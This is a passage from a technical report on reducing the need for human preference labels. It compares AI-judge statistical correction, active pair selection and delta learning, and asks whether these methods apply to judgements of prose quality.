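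Dorner and colleagues also prove that no other unbiased method can beat the tuned estimate if the labels are yes-or-no and the sample is random.

The limit doesn't apply to the 90% row in the previous table, where 1,390 is almost 2.8 times 500. The proof's condition isn't met there, because the model wins only half its comparisons while the judge agrees with people 90% of the time. But few judges are that good at predicting preferences. With evenly matched models, a judge needs about 85% agreement to double the value of the human labels. If OpenAI's contractors made independent mistakes, even a perfect judge would match one contractor's labels only about 84% of the time. Noise in ordinary preference labels can therefore be enough to keep the saving below half.

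The experiments are consistent with this. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the gain came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it. Earlier studies rarely found gains above 50%.

Having the judge report a probability instead of only a verdict consistently helped on MMLU. Developers can also split the prompts into groups and sample each separately, but Dorner and colleagues found that for the best models this seldom gained more than a further factor of two over ordinary grouped sampling. The most promising tasks are those where judging is much easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four.

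All of this applies only to measuring a model. The correction can't supply better preference pairs for training a reward model, because it adjusts an average and leaves each individual label unchanged.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Active selection tries to get more from each label by choosing informative pairs. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 30 open models answer every prompt. A reward model predicts each answer's score and how uncertain that prediction is. A selection rule then picks two of the 30 answers, a judge labels them, and the reward model learns from the new label before the next batch.

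The team at ETH Zurich compared several selection rules on the UltraFeedback prompts. It used each resulting dataset to tune an 8-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimization and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the gains in percentage points over the starting model.

| Rule for choosing the two answers | Tuned model, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
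|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| The most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that both look good | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| The largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| One answer likely to be good and one likely to be bad | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Always Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, with no judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Choosing the most uncertain comparisons produced a worse tuned model than choosing pairs at random, because two similarly good answers give the model little to learn from. With either of the rules that seek a large gap, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better tuned model than 60,000 random ones, which is the basis for the paper's claim that one-sixth of the labels can suffice. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match a full dataset built without active selection, a much smaller reduction in labels.

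One of the four benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2, is scored by an AI judge and accounts for much of the improvement. Without it, the average gain is 8.3 points for the rule in the fifth row and 3.6 for random pairs, so the rule's advantage is smaller but remains.

These labels all came from an AI judge, and the method generates 30 answers for every two it uses. The extra generation could still be worthwhile when each label is a $30 expert judgement. But an AI judge is usually right about pairs with a large gap in quality, so a developer who chooses such pairs may have less need for human labels. Routing instead sends people the pairs that are close in quality.

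Active selection doesn't always beat random selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it in online training, where each model keeps generating new pairs of its own answers. The selection rule first picked the prompts on which the model was least certain, then pairs with a large gap in the reward implied by the model's own probabilities. It gave no consistent improvement over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per cycle.

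Selecting pairs did help one fragile model, Gemma 2B. Training on random pairs sometimes badly damaged its general abilities, with an average loss of 9.6 points in one setting, while training on selected pairs left them unchanged. The difference was much smaller for stronger models, such as Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, used only AI labels, and tried no models larger than 7 billion parameters.

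The two studies may disagree because their answers came from different sources. Thirty different models produce a wide variety of answers for a selection rule to choose from, while several answers from one model are often much alike. If this is the reason, active selection should help most for datasets built from many models' answers, and least for on-policy data.

### Learning from two weak answers

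The method in the last row of the table uses no labels from people or an AI judge. It relies on delta learning, in which a model learns from the difference between two answers even if it could have written a better answer than either. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested this by having Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters answer the prompts from the Tulu 3 preference data and always labelling the larger model's answer as preferred.

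They then trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 that had received only supervised fine-tuning. Its average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training it instead on the original Tulu 3 data, with answers from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of labels from GPT-4o, raised the average to 63.0. Even pairs from models with 1.5 billion and 0.5 billion parameters raised it to 59.3, although the better of the two averaged only 45.8.

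Preference training pushes a model towards one answer and away from the other. Mistakes that both answers share largely cancel out, so the model learns mainly from what makes one answer better than the other. Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple classifier. They show that two poor teachers can improve a better student if one teacher is more accurate than the other and their errors don't reinforce the student's own.

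In a small experiment, a Llama model used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it on pairs that preferred three headings over two raised the average to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. The model had learned to add headings, and nothing in the pairs limited how many.

The same can happen with any feature that differs consistently between the two models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model trained partly on such pairs, found a length bias in the unfiltered preference data. Its developers limited the difference in length between the two answers in each pair, which made the model's answers much shorter but lowered its benchmark scores somewhat. They also found that delta pairs and GPT-labelled pairs improved different skills, so they used both.

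Delta learning has other limits:

- **The gap has to be large enough.** Results improved until the answers differed by about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off.
- **The answers can be too good.** Pairing Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model with its 32- or 14-billion-parameter version made the trained model worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that training pushed it away from rejected answers that were better than its own.
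- **The pairs suit some uses better than others.** In the ETH Zurich study, fixed Qwen pairs gave the best tuned model but a much worse reward model than random pairs did. They also did poorly with two other training methods.

Later results are weaker. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), whose tests include a 1-billion-parameter model, training on preference pairs from Qwen3 models of different sizes changed average benchmark scores by about −1.0% to +1.6%.

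### Whether this works for linguistic quality

None of the studies described here tested its method on prose quality. Their benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, code, safety, instruction following and general preference. The Reddit summaries come closest, since a good summary has to be coherent, but the labels don't rate the writing separately from the content.

The nearest evidence for fluency is Meta's MENLO project, in which Whitehouse and colleagues extended native speakers' ratings by training an AI judge on them. They did not test how few human labels would have been enough.

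The statistical correction is the easiest of these methods to apply to prose, because we can use its formula to estimate the benefit in advance. General-purpose judges agreed with the annotators of WritingPreferenceBench 53.9% of the time on average. If a judge did no better when comparing two evenly matched models, adding its labels to 500 human labels would give an estimate as precise as one from 503 human labels alone. If the judge matched the still unconfirmed 81.8% that one generative reward model reached in English, the estimate would be as precise as one from about 840.

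Using expert labels as examples looks more promising for training. A developer could retrieve pairs in which a writer chose the less padded passage and show them to the AI judge, ideally with the writer's reasons. The two Skywork reward models in WritingPreferenceBench scored near chance, but they seem to predate this method, so their scores are little evidence of how well it works.

Delta learning would need pairs that reliably differ in prose quality. Model size may not predict this, because a larger model may write more accurately without writing better. A developer could instead pair passages by skilled writers with a model's versions of the same content. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experts preferred the human passage to the one from a prompted model in 82.7% of such pairs, so labeling the human passage as better would usually match their preferences, and nobody would have to judge each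 pair. But a model trained this way might learn whatever most easily distinguishes human text, such as shorter sentences or rarer words, and exaggerate it as the Llama model did with headings.
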